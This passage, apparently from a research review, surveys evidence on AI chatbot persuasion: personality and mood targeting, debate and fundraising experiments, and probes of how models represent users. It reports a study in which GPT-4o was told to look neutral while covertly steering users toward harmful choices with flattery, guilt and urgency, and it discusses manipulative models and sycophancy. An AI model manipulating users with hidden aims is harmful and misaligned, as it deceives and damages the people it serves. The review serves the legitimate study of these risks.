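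In the first study, which had 120 participants, people who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness preferred the advertisement written for people high in that trait, but agreeableness made no clear difference. A replication with 471 people found the same pattern, with weaker effects. Both studies compared advertisements written for opposite ends of a trait, without a generic one, and measured participants' ratings rather than phone purchases.

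Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had reached a different conclusion in an earlier experiment. They put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompts and found that its messages were persuasive, but no more so when it used the details, according to the summary in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded with a letter that asked whether demographics were the right basis for personalization. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts discussed how researchers could measure personalized persuasion robustly.

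The objection is reasonable, because two women of 60 who vote the same way may oppose a new housing development for different reasons, and a message for "older women" will suit at most one of them. But if poor data were the main problem, better data should have produced a larger gain. In the 2025 experiments, the chatbots received each participant's explanation of their own view, which seems more useful for changing that view than a personality score, and the gain still stayed below one point.

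Teeny and Matz could fairly object that those experiments did not include personality traits or moral values. Teeny remains optimistic about the technology, and told Kellogg Insight that AI could potentially tailor a message as precisely as an individual seller "with all the information possible". That is hard to rule out, but the experiments so far show little sign of it.

### Advertisements and donation appeals written by models

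Advertisements offer a more direct test of targeting by trait. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people an advertisement for a fictional phone. Either a person or GPT-3.5 had written the text for people high in openness or in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, against 3.69 for everyone else. The neuroticism advertisement did no better with its intended audience, who rated their intention at 3.77 against 4.15 for others, though that difference could be due to chance.

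The openness result is weaker than it looks because it compares two groups of people who saw the same advertisement, and people who are open to new experiences may be more interested in new phones anyway. Ruling that out requires a two-audience comparison like the one in the Facebook campaigns.

In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues used general sales techniques, such as citing experts or saying that a product is popular, instead of matching advertisements to personality. Each of 800 people chose between an advertisement made by people and one made with newer AI models, including the image. They preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. Its advantage was clearest for appeals to authority (63.0%), and it had no clear advantage when it said that time was running out (51.5%). The study shows that a model can make an advertisement people prefer to a human-made one without knowing anything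 about the reader. It did not test personalized advertisements, so it does not show that general techniques work better than matching.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed participants six short social media posts for six cancer charities and let them divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were meant for a very different person.

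In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, but they raised more than posts aimed at the wrong person. In the second, with 642 people, each personalized post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a badly matched one. A personalized post raised about a quarter of a cent more than a generic one. Because everyone had the same fixed bonus, some of that gain may have come at the expense of the other charities.

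It is unclear why the results changed between the experiments. Both used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and were offered a prize for the most effective appeals. These differences might explain the gain, but the data do not show that personalization helped the human posts more than GPT-4.5's.

Participants' ratings suggest that avoiding a mismatch with the reader mattered more than personalizing GPT-4.5's posts. In the second experiment, participants rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts 4.93, and posts personalized for someone else 4.55. But ratings are an imperfect guide to behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how people felt about it during conversations about giving to charity, but did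 not consistently change how much they gave.

### More information, faster

A better user model adds too little to explain why chatbots are so persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The AI was instructed to provide information. On policy questions, it moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

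The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back and let them practise against the AI, study how it worked, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and was exactly as persuasive as they were. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

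Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. This is an association, and the slower AI differed in both the length and the timing of its messages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the link between the number of claims and persuasion fits the 2025 results, and it would explain why human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

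People rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, as one would expect. They also felt less understood by it, by nearly 7 points, although nobody had told it to be less attentive. Perhaps people see a long, detailed answer as a sign that their question was taken seriously. If so, the information and the feeling of being understood are hard to separate, and ranking facts first may understate what attunement contributes.

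In another experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had worked for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI again did better, raising 21.3 pence more per person than a neutral conversation, while the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants also rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

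### From paid surveys to real campaigns

There is no agreement about how much of this would carry over to a real campaign. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In the US election experiment, chatbots moved candidate preference by two to three points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai think chatbots could therefore be much more influential than conventional campaign media, but they point out that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. The participants in those election experiments talked to the AI knowing that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

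The chatbots moved people by about ten points in Canada and Poland, roughly three times as much as in the United States, perhaps because most Americans had already heard nearly everything a chatbot could tell them about Donald Trump. The experiments were not designed to explain this difference, but if prior exposure is the reason, the effects should be weakest in the kind of race on which campaigns spend the most.

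The effects also fade. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after roughly six weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

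A rough calculation shows how a large effect in an experiment could become a small one in an election. Suppose one voter in 50 has a ten-minute conversation with a campaign's chatbot and moves ten points towards its candidate. The average shift across all voters is then 0.2 points, or 0.03 points if only 15% of the effect lasts until election day. A less persuasive advertisement could shift the average more if nearly everyone saw it.

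The number of conversations therefore matters, and it may be growing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Repeated conversations might keep an effect from fading. But it is unclear, according to the 2025 study, how many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion without being paid.

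Personal data might matter more in real campaigns than the experiments suggest. Participants in the experiments had already agreed to talk to the chatbot, so personalization could only help by making its arguments more convincing. A real campaign first has to get people to reply. A voter whose son is waiting for an operation is probably more likely to answer a message about his hospital than one about hospitals in general, even if it is no better as an argument. To test this, researchers would have to send both kinds of message to people who are free to ignore them, then count how many start a conversation and how many change their minds.

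## Messages adapted to a person's emotional state

Passing emotional states may be better targets for persuasion than personality traits, because a state can suggest when to send a message as well as what to say. Meta-analysis puts the effect of targeting personality traits close to zero. However, there is very little field evidence on targeting emotional states. A huge experiment on Facebook tested whether moods spread, but not whether they could be exploited. Most tests of mood-matched advertising have relied on guesses about people's moods, and the most striking result for chatbots comes from a study with 24 participants.

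### Why states differ from traits

Someone who is extraverted in March will almost certainly be extraverted in June, but anger or loneliness can pass within minutes. This makes emotional states hard to target using stored data. An advertiser who infers from a woman's posts that she was sad on Monday may not reach her until Tuesday, when she is fine.

A conversation removes much of this difficulty because the user chooses when to start it, and if her mood changes partway through, her next message may well show it.

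A person's emotional state may also show when they are more vulnerable to persuasion. People who are frightened or worn out may have less patience for comparing prices and a stronger wish for anything that promises relief. Low moods don't always help a seller, though, since a sad person may not feel like buying anything.

A persuader could therefore gain from fit, by choosing a message that suits the person's mood, or from timing, by choosing a moment when the person is easier to persuade. The two are easy to confuse. If lonely users often renew a subscription after reading a message about loneliness, the message may have suited them, or lonely users may renew more often whatever they read. To tell which, researchers need to test fit by sending different messages to people in the same mood, and timing by sending the same message to people in different moods. Companion apps that make an emotional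 appeal just as a user says goodbye may benefit from both.

### Emotional contagion on Facebook

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment in January 2012 on 689,003 Facebook users who didn't know they were taking part. Facebook's News Feed, which selects the friends' posts each user sees, omitted some posts containing a positive word for one group and some containing a negative word for another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user. For control groups, the News Feed omitted a similar proportion of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

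When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest change was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

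Kramer and colleagues reply that the intervention was mild, that many other things affect people's moods, and that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size. They estimate that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This is a reasonable point, and advertisers also profit from tiny changes in response rates. But nobody in the experiment fitted messages to users' moods or tried to persuade them of anything, so at most it shows that a platform can slightly alter moods.

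Even that is uncertain, because the software measured word use rather than feelings. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply imitating their friends, since they used more negative words when they saw fewer positive posts. Tact might produce the same pattern if people hesitate to share good news when their friends seem to have none.

The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. This might matter more than the change in mood to a company that depends on its users' activity, because it gives the company a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed.

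The lack of consent caused an outcry. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on human research. But he was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

### The 2017 reports about insecure teenagers

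Three years later, news outlets reported that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure. According to The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017), a 23-page internal document outlined how the company could pinpoint "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Two Australian executives wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank, and it covered users as young as 14, according to SFist (2017). The document mainly offered information about when users felt "anxious", "defeated" or "overwhelmed", among other states.

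Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the premise of the story misleading. The company said that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that it had never used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

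In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg eight years later, Senator Charles Grassley (2025) said that the denial appeared misleading. He quoted internal messages in which Joel Kaplan, then the company's head of global public policy, asked whether they really couldn't confirm that Facebook didn't target people by insecurity or mood. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then its deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman may only have meant that he couldn't rule out advertisers doing this with Facebook's ordinary tools, so his reply isn't an admission. But it is hard to reconcile with such a confident public denial.

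Wynn-Williams (2025), a former policy director at Facebook, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years there. She says the company used deleted posts and private conversations, as well as health and financial data from brokers. Grassley's letter repeats her allegation that when a teenage girl took down a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight-loss supplements.

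These allegations would be serious even if the advertisements had no effect, and none of the documents measures whether they did. The pitch is evidence of what Facebook's staff thought a bank would pay for. A girl who has just deleted a selfie may be unusually receptive to a weight-loss advertisement, but she may have been worried about her appearance all month, in which case the advertiser gained little by choosing that moment.

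### Field tests of mood-matched advertising

Some of the better evidence concerns messages that don't match a person's mood. Puccinelli, Wilcox and Grewal report six studies in *Consumers’ Response to Commercials*, including a field experiment on the streaming service Hulu. People in a sad or otherwise low-energy mood, for example after a sad film, were less likely to watch very energetic commercials or remember the advertiser. Watching a commercial or remembering the advertiser is still some way from buying the product. The finding agrees with the research on motives, where part of the apparent benefit of a good match was the harm done by a bad one. In this case, attunement and effective advertising lead to the same choice, since a considerate person would also avoid playing something loud and energetic to someone who was sad.

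Digiday's *Project Feels* describes how USA Today, The New York Times and ESPN let advertisers target people by the mood that an article or sports result is likely to produce. ESPN, for example, might show holiday advertisements to fans whose team keeps winning. USA Today's network reported that a charity's advertisements led to a 25% higher donation rate when they were shown to people reading inspirational stories than when they were untargeted. But the targeting relied on the emotions the stories were likely to evoke, and people who choose inspirational stories may already be more generous. According to Digiday, the biggest challenge for this kind of advertising is proving that it works.

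Advertisers can use weather as a crude substitute for mood because they can observe it for everyone. *Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness* (2017) uses field data on more than six million mobile users. People bought more, and sooner, in sunshine than under cloud, and less in rain. Compared with a neutral message, one about avoiding a loss reduced the boost from sunshine but softened the drop from rain. This is the pattern one would expect if the fit between message and mood mattered, and the study measured real purchases, so it is probably the most informative of these tests.

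Weißmüller, Schrempf and Bornemann found the opposite effect of rain in *Exploring the effect of weather targeting on online advertising effectiveness*. They showed the same banner to all visitors to a German weather website, and people in rainy places clicked on it 40% more often than people in good weather. The results may not conflict, because clicks are not purchases and the two studies' audiences were doing different things. Researchers also cannot randomize the weather as they can an advertisement's wording. Rain keeps people indoors and changes what they need, so we cannot infer how anyone felt from the weather alone.

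### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

The most direct test with a chatbot is *Sensed but Not Told*, by Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues. Twenty-four participants each wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in heart-rate and pupil sensors and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. In each, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held on a subject such as education or the cost of living.

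In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with the resting levels of both. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone, and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the data nor these instructions.

In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, including the two after participants learned about the sensing, participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). On average, sensing added 0.57 points of movement on a seven-point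 scale.

If that is accurate, the effect is about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than twenty times what Hackenburg and colleagues gained by giving chatbots personal data. But the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, or from 1 to 18 points. A study of 24 people can detect only large effects, so its estimate of any effect it detects is likely to be too high. If four of the 25 conversations had gone the other way, a simple test would no longer find a significant difference between 53% and 26%.

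A more basic problem is that the main experiment always gave the chatbot the data and the instruction to use it together. A chatbot told to think about its listener's state might argue better even if the heart-rate data were useless. In a small earlier test by Wei and colleagues, four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies adapted to a person's emotion. They saw adaptation 99.6% of the time when the model had both the data and the instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone, and 2.8% with the data alone. The combination clearly changed the replies, but the judges did not rate how persuasive they were.

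We also don't know whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. A participant's heart may have sped up from anger, from interest, or because a flashing red light showed that their 50 seconds to reply were running out. It would have helped to give the chatbot another participant's signals in some conversations. If it had been just as persuasive with those signals, attunement could not explain the result.

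A simpler explanation may be that the chatbot with sensing persuaded people by being more assertive, which requires no sensor. In the transcripts, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing, and conversations were slightly shorter. The chatbot could write only two sentences at a time, so every question left less room for argument. In the large British study of political chatbots, drawing out people's views before arguing also worked less well than a plain instruction to persuade.

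Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. The difference in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance, while the effect on opinions showed no clear change. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Disclosure always came second, so its effect can't be separated from whatever else changed over the session. The ratings dropped abruptly at that point, which fits disclosure better than growing boredom. The sample is too small to tell whether disclosure protected participants' opinions from the persuader's influence.

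### Hidden aims in financial and emotional decisions

A chatbot may not need to work on people's emotions to steer them toward worse choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker for up to $150 or resolving a quarrel with a close friend. For each situation, they rated four options, one designed to be the best, then discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

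The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. The second aimed to appear neutral while steering the user away from the best option and toward a particular harmful one. For the fitness tracker, the harmful option was a product available only by pre-order, with no reviews. For the quarrel, it was venting anger at the friend. The third chatbot had the same aim, plus instructions to analyse the user's vulnerabilities and emotions and choose from a list of manipulative strategies, such as flattery and guilt.

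The table shows how often people's preferred option changed for the worse or for the better. Changes for the worse include moving from one harmful option to another. (The financial figures come from the detailed results and differ slightly from those in the paper's abstract.)

| Decision and change | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
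| Financial, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim more than doubled harmful changes in financial decisions and more than tripled them in emotional ones. The emotional analysis and strategies had no detectable additional effect. Personality data cannot explain these increases, because all three chatbots had each participant's personality traits and instructions to tailor their advice to those traits.

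This doesn't show that emotional targeting is useless, because each group had only about 40 people and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It is also unclear how much the two manipulative chatbots differed. In the instructions that Sabour and colleagues printed, only the chatbot with strategies had to analyse emotions and vulnerabilities, but they write in their description of the method that both did. A capable model with a hidden aim might also exploit feelings without being told to.

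The participants also had few real feelings for a chatbot to exploit. They were imagining themselves in somebody else's situation, and the researchers had, for good ethical reasons, excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness. People pretending to be insecure about their appearance are poor substitutes for people who really are insecure about it.

The chatbot with strategies changed its tactics to suit the subject. It tried to create pleasant associations with the harmful option in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of its replies about purchases, where it relied more on diversion and urgency. In the financial conversations, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the chatbot that had only the hidden aim. That difference could be due to chance, or the extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the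 emotional conversations, fewer than 10% of either chatbot's users mentioned such signs.

Sabour and colleagues also examined whether some people were easier to mislead, and report that low self-esteem was associated with worse financial decisions. But they tested 27 personal characteristics and circumstances for each of two kinds of decision, and only two of the 54 associations were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance.

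### What a decisive field test would need

A decisive test would have to separate the effect of matching a message to a person's mood from the effect of when it is sent, while keeping the persuader's aim the same. A subscription app could run such a test on its renewal offers. It would first ask users how they felt, so that researchers didn't have to rely only on the chatbot's guess. Some users would then receive a message matched to their current mood, others the single message that works best across all users, and others a message matched to a different user's mood. Every message would give the same price and facts. Comparing the first two groups would show how much matching changes the response relative to the best single message, and comparing the first group with the third would show whether the message has to match the user's own mood.

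The effect of timing needs to be tested separately. The app would wait until a user reported a low mood, then choose at random whether to show the standard offer immediately or on a later day when the user felt better. Comparing lonely users with cheerful ones would not be enough, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

The app would have to assign people to messages itself, rather than leave the choice to an advertising platform's delivery software. It should record renewals, cancellations, refund requests and what users think of their decision a month later. Fitted messages would look like good service if they brought in more renewals that people were still happy with, and like exploitation if they mostly brought in renewals that people regretted.

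The test would also have to be large. If 10% of users renew after the general message and 11% after the adapted one, researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half that size would require about four times as many people.

Nobody should exploit lonely people to learn whether it works, but researchers could test a goal that serves the user, such as joining a free sleep course. Messages that work for this might be less effective at getting people to do something harmful. A company that already adapts its messages to users' moods could also turn this off for a random group, which would expose nobody to a new risk. Outside researchers would need access to the results, and the company might have little reason to share them.

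## What models infer about users, and whether one ability serves both ends

A chatbot that adapts to a user's mood first has to estimate that mood, and it could use the same estimate to comfort the user or to sell them something. Researchers can now find estimates of a user's age, education and feelings inside language models, and can change a model's answers by altering some of these estimates. This makes it plausible that teaching a model to understand people also teaches it to persuade them. But nobody seems to have measured empathy and persuasion across the same set of models, so the idea remains largely untested.

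### The shared-ability argument

The argument has three steps:

1. To be attuned to someone, a chatbot needs an accurate model of her.
2. An accurate model of her shows what would move her.
3. So training that makes the chatbot more attuned also makes it more persuasive.

The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that if models can quickly infer facts about the author of a text, any future model with bad aims is much better placed to deceive or manipulate its users. A deceiver has to keep track of what the listener already believes, because she may stop trusting it if it makes an unbelievable claim. Similarly, the privacy paper *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inferences about users as both central to personalization and a growing privacy risk.

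Attunement means noticing what someone feels, so it requires a user model almost by definition, but it may not need a detailed one. To comfort the woman who writes at one in the morning, a chatbot has to know that she is lonely and perhaps whether she has anyone to call. Knowing whether she buys on impulse and how closely she looks at prices would help it sell her a renewal. Knowing that she is lonely is useful for both purposes, but much of the other information is useful for only one.

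The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that training makes a chatbot more attuned by improving its user model. Training might instead teach it better conversational habits, such as asking a question before giving advice, which would make it seem more attuned to almost everyone without improving its user model.

### How much models can infer from a conversation

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of research, including a game that tested how well people and models infer personal facts. In 5,060 conversations, one player hid or revealed a fact about themselves. Human readers were right 53% of the time, and the best of 35 models about 57%. Open models, which anyone can download and adjust, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning.

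If chance accuracy was 50%, the human readers scored barely above chance and the best ordinary model scored seven points above it. Luck probably explains little of the model's lead, because if every model judged every conversation, picking the best of 35 equally good models would inflate the top score by only about 1.5 points.

People already find chatbots empathetic, and in the donation experiment they rated Claude Opus 4.6 above professional fundraisers. Yet ordinary models apparently score not much better than chance at working out what people hold back. This counts against the idea that attunement needs a deep model of the user. The models' replies probably feel attuned mainly because they respond well to what users say openly.

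The jump to 74% is more worrying, because it suggests that the conversations contained clues that ordinary models missed and that developers can train models to use. This gives some support to the idea that training can improve user modelling. But correctly guessing a fact about a user is different from comforting or persuading them, so the result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models became better at either.

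Personal attributes are much easier to infer when users aren't hiding them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations about mental health. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and it did somewhat better on demographic and socioeconomic attributes (80.4%) than on mental health (74.6%). Accuracy rose to 94.3% when any of its top three guesses counted, but many attributes had so few possible values that three guesses covered most of them.

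Real patients may be vaguer than artificial ones, so the 76.5% figure could be too high for real users. Still, a user who confides in a chatbot is more like the artificial patients than like a player trying to keep a secret.

### Finding a user model inside a network

Correct guesses show that a model can infer something when asked, but not whether it makes the same inference unasked during an ordinary conversation. To find out, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next word.

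The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns them into an estimate of, for example, whether the user is lonely. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect conversations and label each one, here as "lonely" or "not lonely".
2. They run the language model on the conversations and record its activations at a chosen layer and point in the text. The model itself does not change.
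3. They find a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lonely users and low for others.
4. They test the formula on conversations that they did not use to build it.

The probe computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−*s*). In a toy network with only two activations, 1.5 and 0.4, weights of 1.2 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.8 give a score of 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.8, which converts to a 69% probability that the user is lonely.

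A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can accurately distinguish two emotions even if changing the activations it reads would not change the emotion of the text the model writes.

Researchers therefore also try changing the activations, a technique called steering. In the toy network, they could subtract 1.5 times each weight from the corresponding activation, which would become −0.3 and 1.15. The probe's estimate would fall from 69% to 15%. If the network then stopped offering comfort, that would be evidence that it had been using the estimate. (Real networks have thousands of activations per layer, and a large enough change can simply garble the output.)

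In 2024, a group led by Yida Chen at Harvard used both techniques to build a chatbot dashboard that displayed the model's estimates of the user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status, and could alter them. One reason to want such a display is that chatbots may give worse answers to people who seem less educated, and those users would have no way of noticing.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether these estimates affect a model's answers. They used causal mediation analysis to measure first how facts about a user in the text changed the model's internal estimate of that user, and then what effect those changes had. The estimate had a causal effect in every language model they tested.

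The estimates need not be accurate to have an effect. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined four open models using probes for demographics that users had stated outright. The probes also responded to names and occupations in line with stereotypes, so a model may treat a nurse as a woman before the nurse has mentioned gender. The shared-ability argument is about accurate user models, but these results show only that language models have some kind of user model.

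*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a model's estimate of who its user is, whether or not that estimate is correct. Its method compresses the estimate into a small set of numbers that researchers can read and rewrite. When the researchers changed the user's inferred intent but not the request, the model's tendency to refuse changed. The estimates also had a similar structure in models that different developers trained independently, so user models are probably not specific to one company's methods.

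Together, these experiments support part of the argument. A language model forms an estimate of its user without being asked, and that estimate can influence different behaviours, including what it answers and whether it answers at all. Comforting and selling could well draw on the same estimate, but these experiments did not test either.

### Reading a user's emotions

Feelings matter more to attunement than age and education do. The most detailed study of emotions inside a language model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", which they could use much like a probe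 to measure how strongly the emotion was present at any point in a text.

To separate the user's emotions from those in the model's reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user cheerfully reports having put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The researchers took one reading at the end of the user's message and another just before the model began its reply. The two readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of .11), so the model was not simply echoing the user's mood. The second reading predicted the reply's emotional tone better than the first (a correlation of .87, against .59).

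The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, even when the user had only mentioned that archaeologists had found edible honey in Egyptian tombs. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user is feeling. If so, the first step of the argument is weaker, because some of what users experience as attunement is warmth that the model can give everyone without inferring anything about them.

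Other replies clearly depend on understanding the user's situation. In one test, a user says they feel great because Tylenol has relieved their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector rose, even though the user still claimed to feel great. A good friend would react similarly, while a system that only matched the user's mood would congratulate them.

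The model also represents the current speaker's emotions and the other person's along different directions. These directions are nearly at right angles, so a change along one has little effect on the other. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters. The model therefore seems to use a general ability to follow people's feelings, which it probably learned from stories and conversations written by people. If so, a model would not have to learn a second way of reading people to sell to them. I think this is the best evidence from inside a network for a shared ability, though it is indirect.

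Steering with emotion vectors changed the model's behaviour, including how often it was sycophantic. But these vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and during a reply that is mostly the assistant's emotion. The result therefore doesn't show that detecting a user's sadness makes the model flatter them.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how each speaker feels but did not find a convincing one. They trained a probe to pick a speaker's emotion from 15 options, and it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model may instead infer a speaker's emotion from earlier parts of the conversation each time it is needed. If so, a user model is more something the network computes repeatedly than a stored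 record that a developer could delete.

Other researchers have found emotional information in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports directions for emotions that are consistent across layers, datasets and languages, and that researchers can use to change the emotion of a text. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) applied probes to social media posts labelled for symptoms of depression. It tested single posts and also many posts by the same person, which comes closer to measuring something more lasting than a passing state.

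### From reading people to persuading them

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, also used probes to look for signs of persuasion. They trained the probes on conversations that GPT-4o had written, with about 100 examples of each category, and applied them to the activations of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3b, as it processed transcripts. The probes estimated whether the listener was being persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

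The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one conversation, the estimated chance of success dropped sharply when the listener refused. It rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!", apparently because the probe scored politeness as agreement.

This study supports the idea that a user model contains clues to what would persuade someone, because one network held information about both the listener's personality and the progress of the persuasion. But Llama was only reading the conversations, and a model that can follow an argument between two people may not be able to persuade someone itself.

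The personality estimates are also doubtful. One listener's estimated neuroticism fell to the bottom of the scale when she agreed to donate, and another's estimated agreeableness dropped when she asked a clarifying question. Personality doesn't change from one sentence to the next, so the probes were probably picking up tone. That makes any link between the estimated traits and successful persuasion partly circular, since someone who has just said yes will sound agreeable.

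Judging what would work and doing it are also separate skills. *PersuasiveToM* (2025) tested eight models on questions about persuasive dialogues. They were good at judging how effective a given strategy would be but worse at selecting the right strategy themselves, especially the smaller models. These models are old by now, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

A persuader may not need to understand its listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that in most persuasion experiments a model can succeed with memorized arguments, standard rhetoric or facts that are new to the listener. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think and want.) This fits the large British experiments, where personal data added less than half a point. An accurate model of the user might still show what would persuade them, but if facts account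 for most of the persuasion, improving that model will add little.

Developers can also build user modelling into a persuader on purpose. *ToMAP* (2025) adds two components to a persuasive model, one that predicts the listener's counterarguments and another that predicts her attitude. It reports that these let the model offer more varied arguments and respond more flexibly to her concerns. Neither component predicts feelings, and a model that predicts objections to a tax policy won't necessarily respond well to someone whose dog has died.

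### Ability and motive in people

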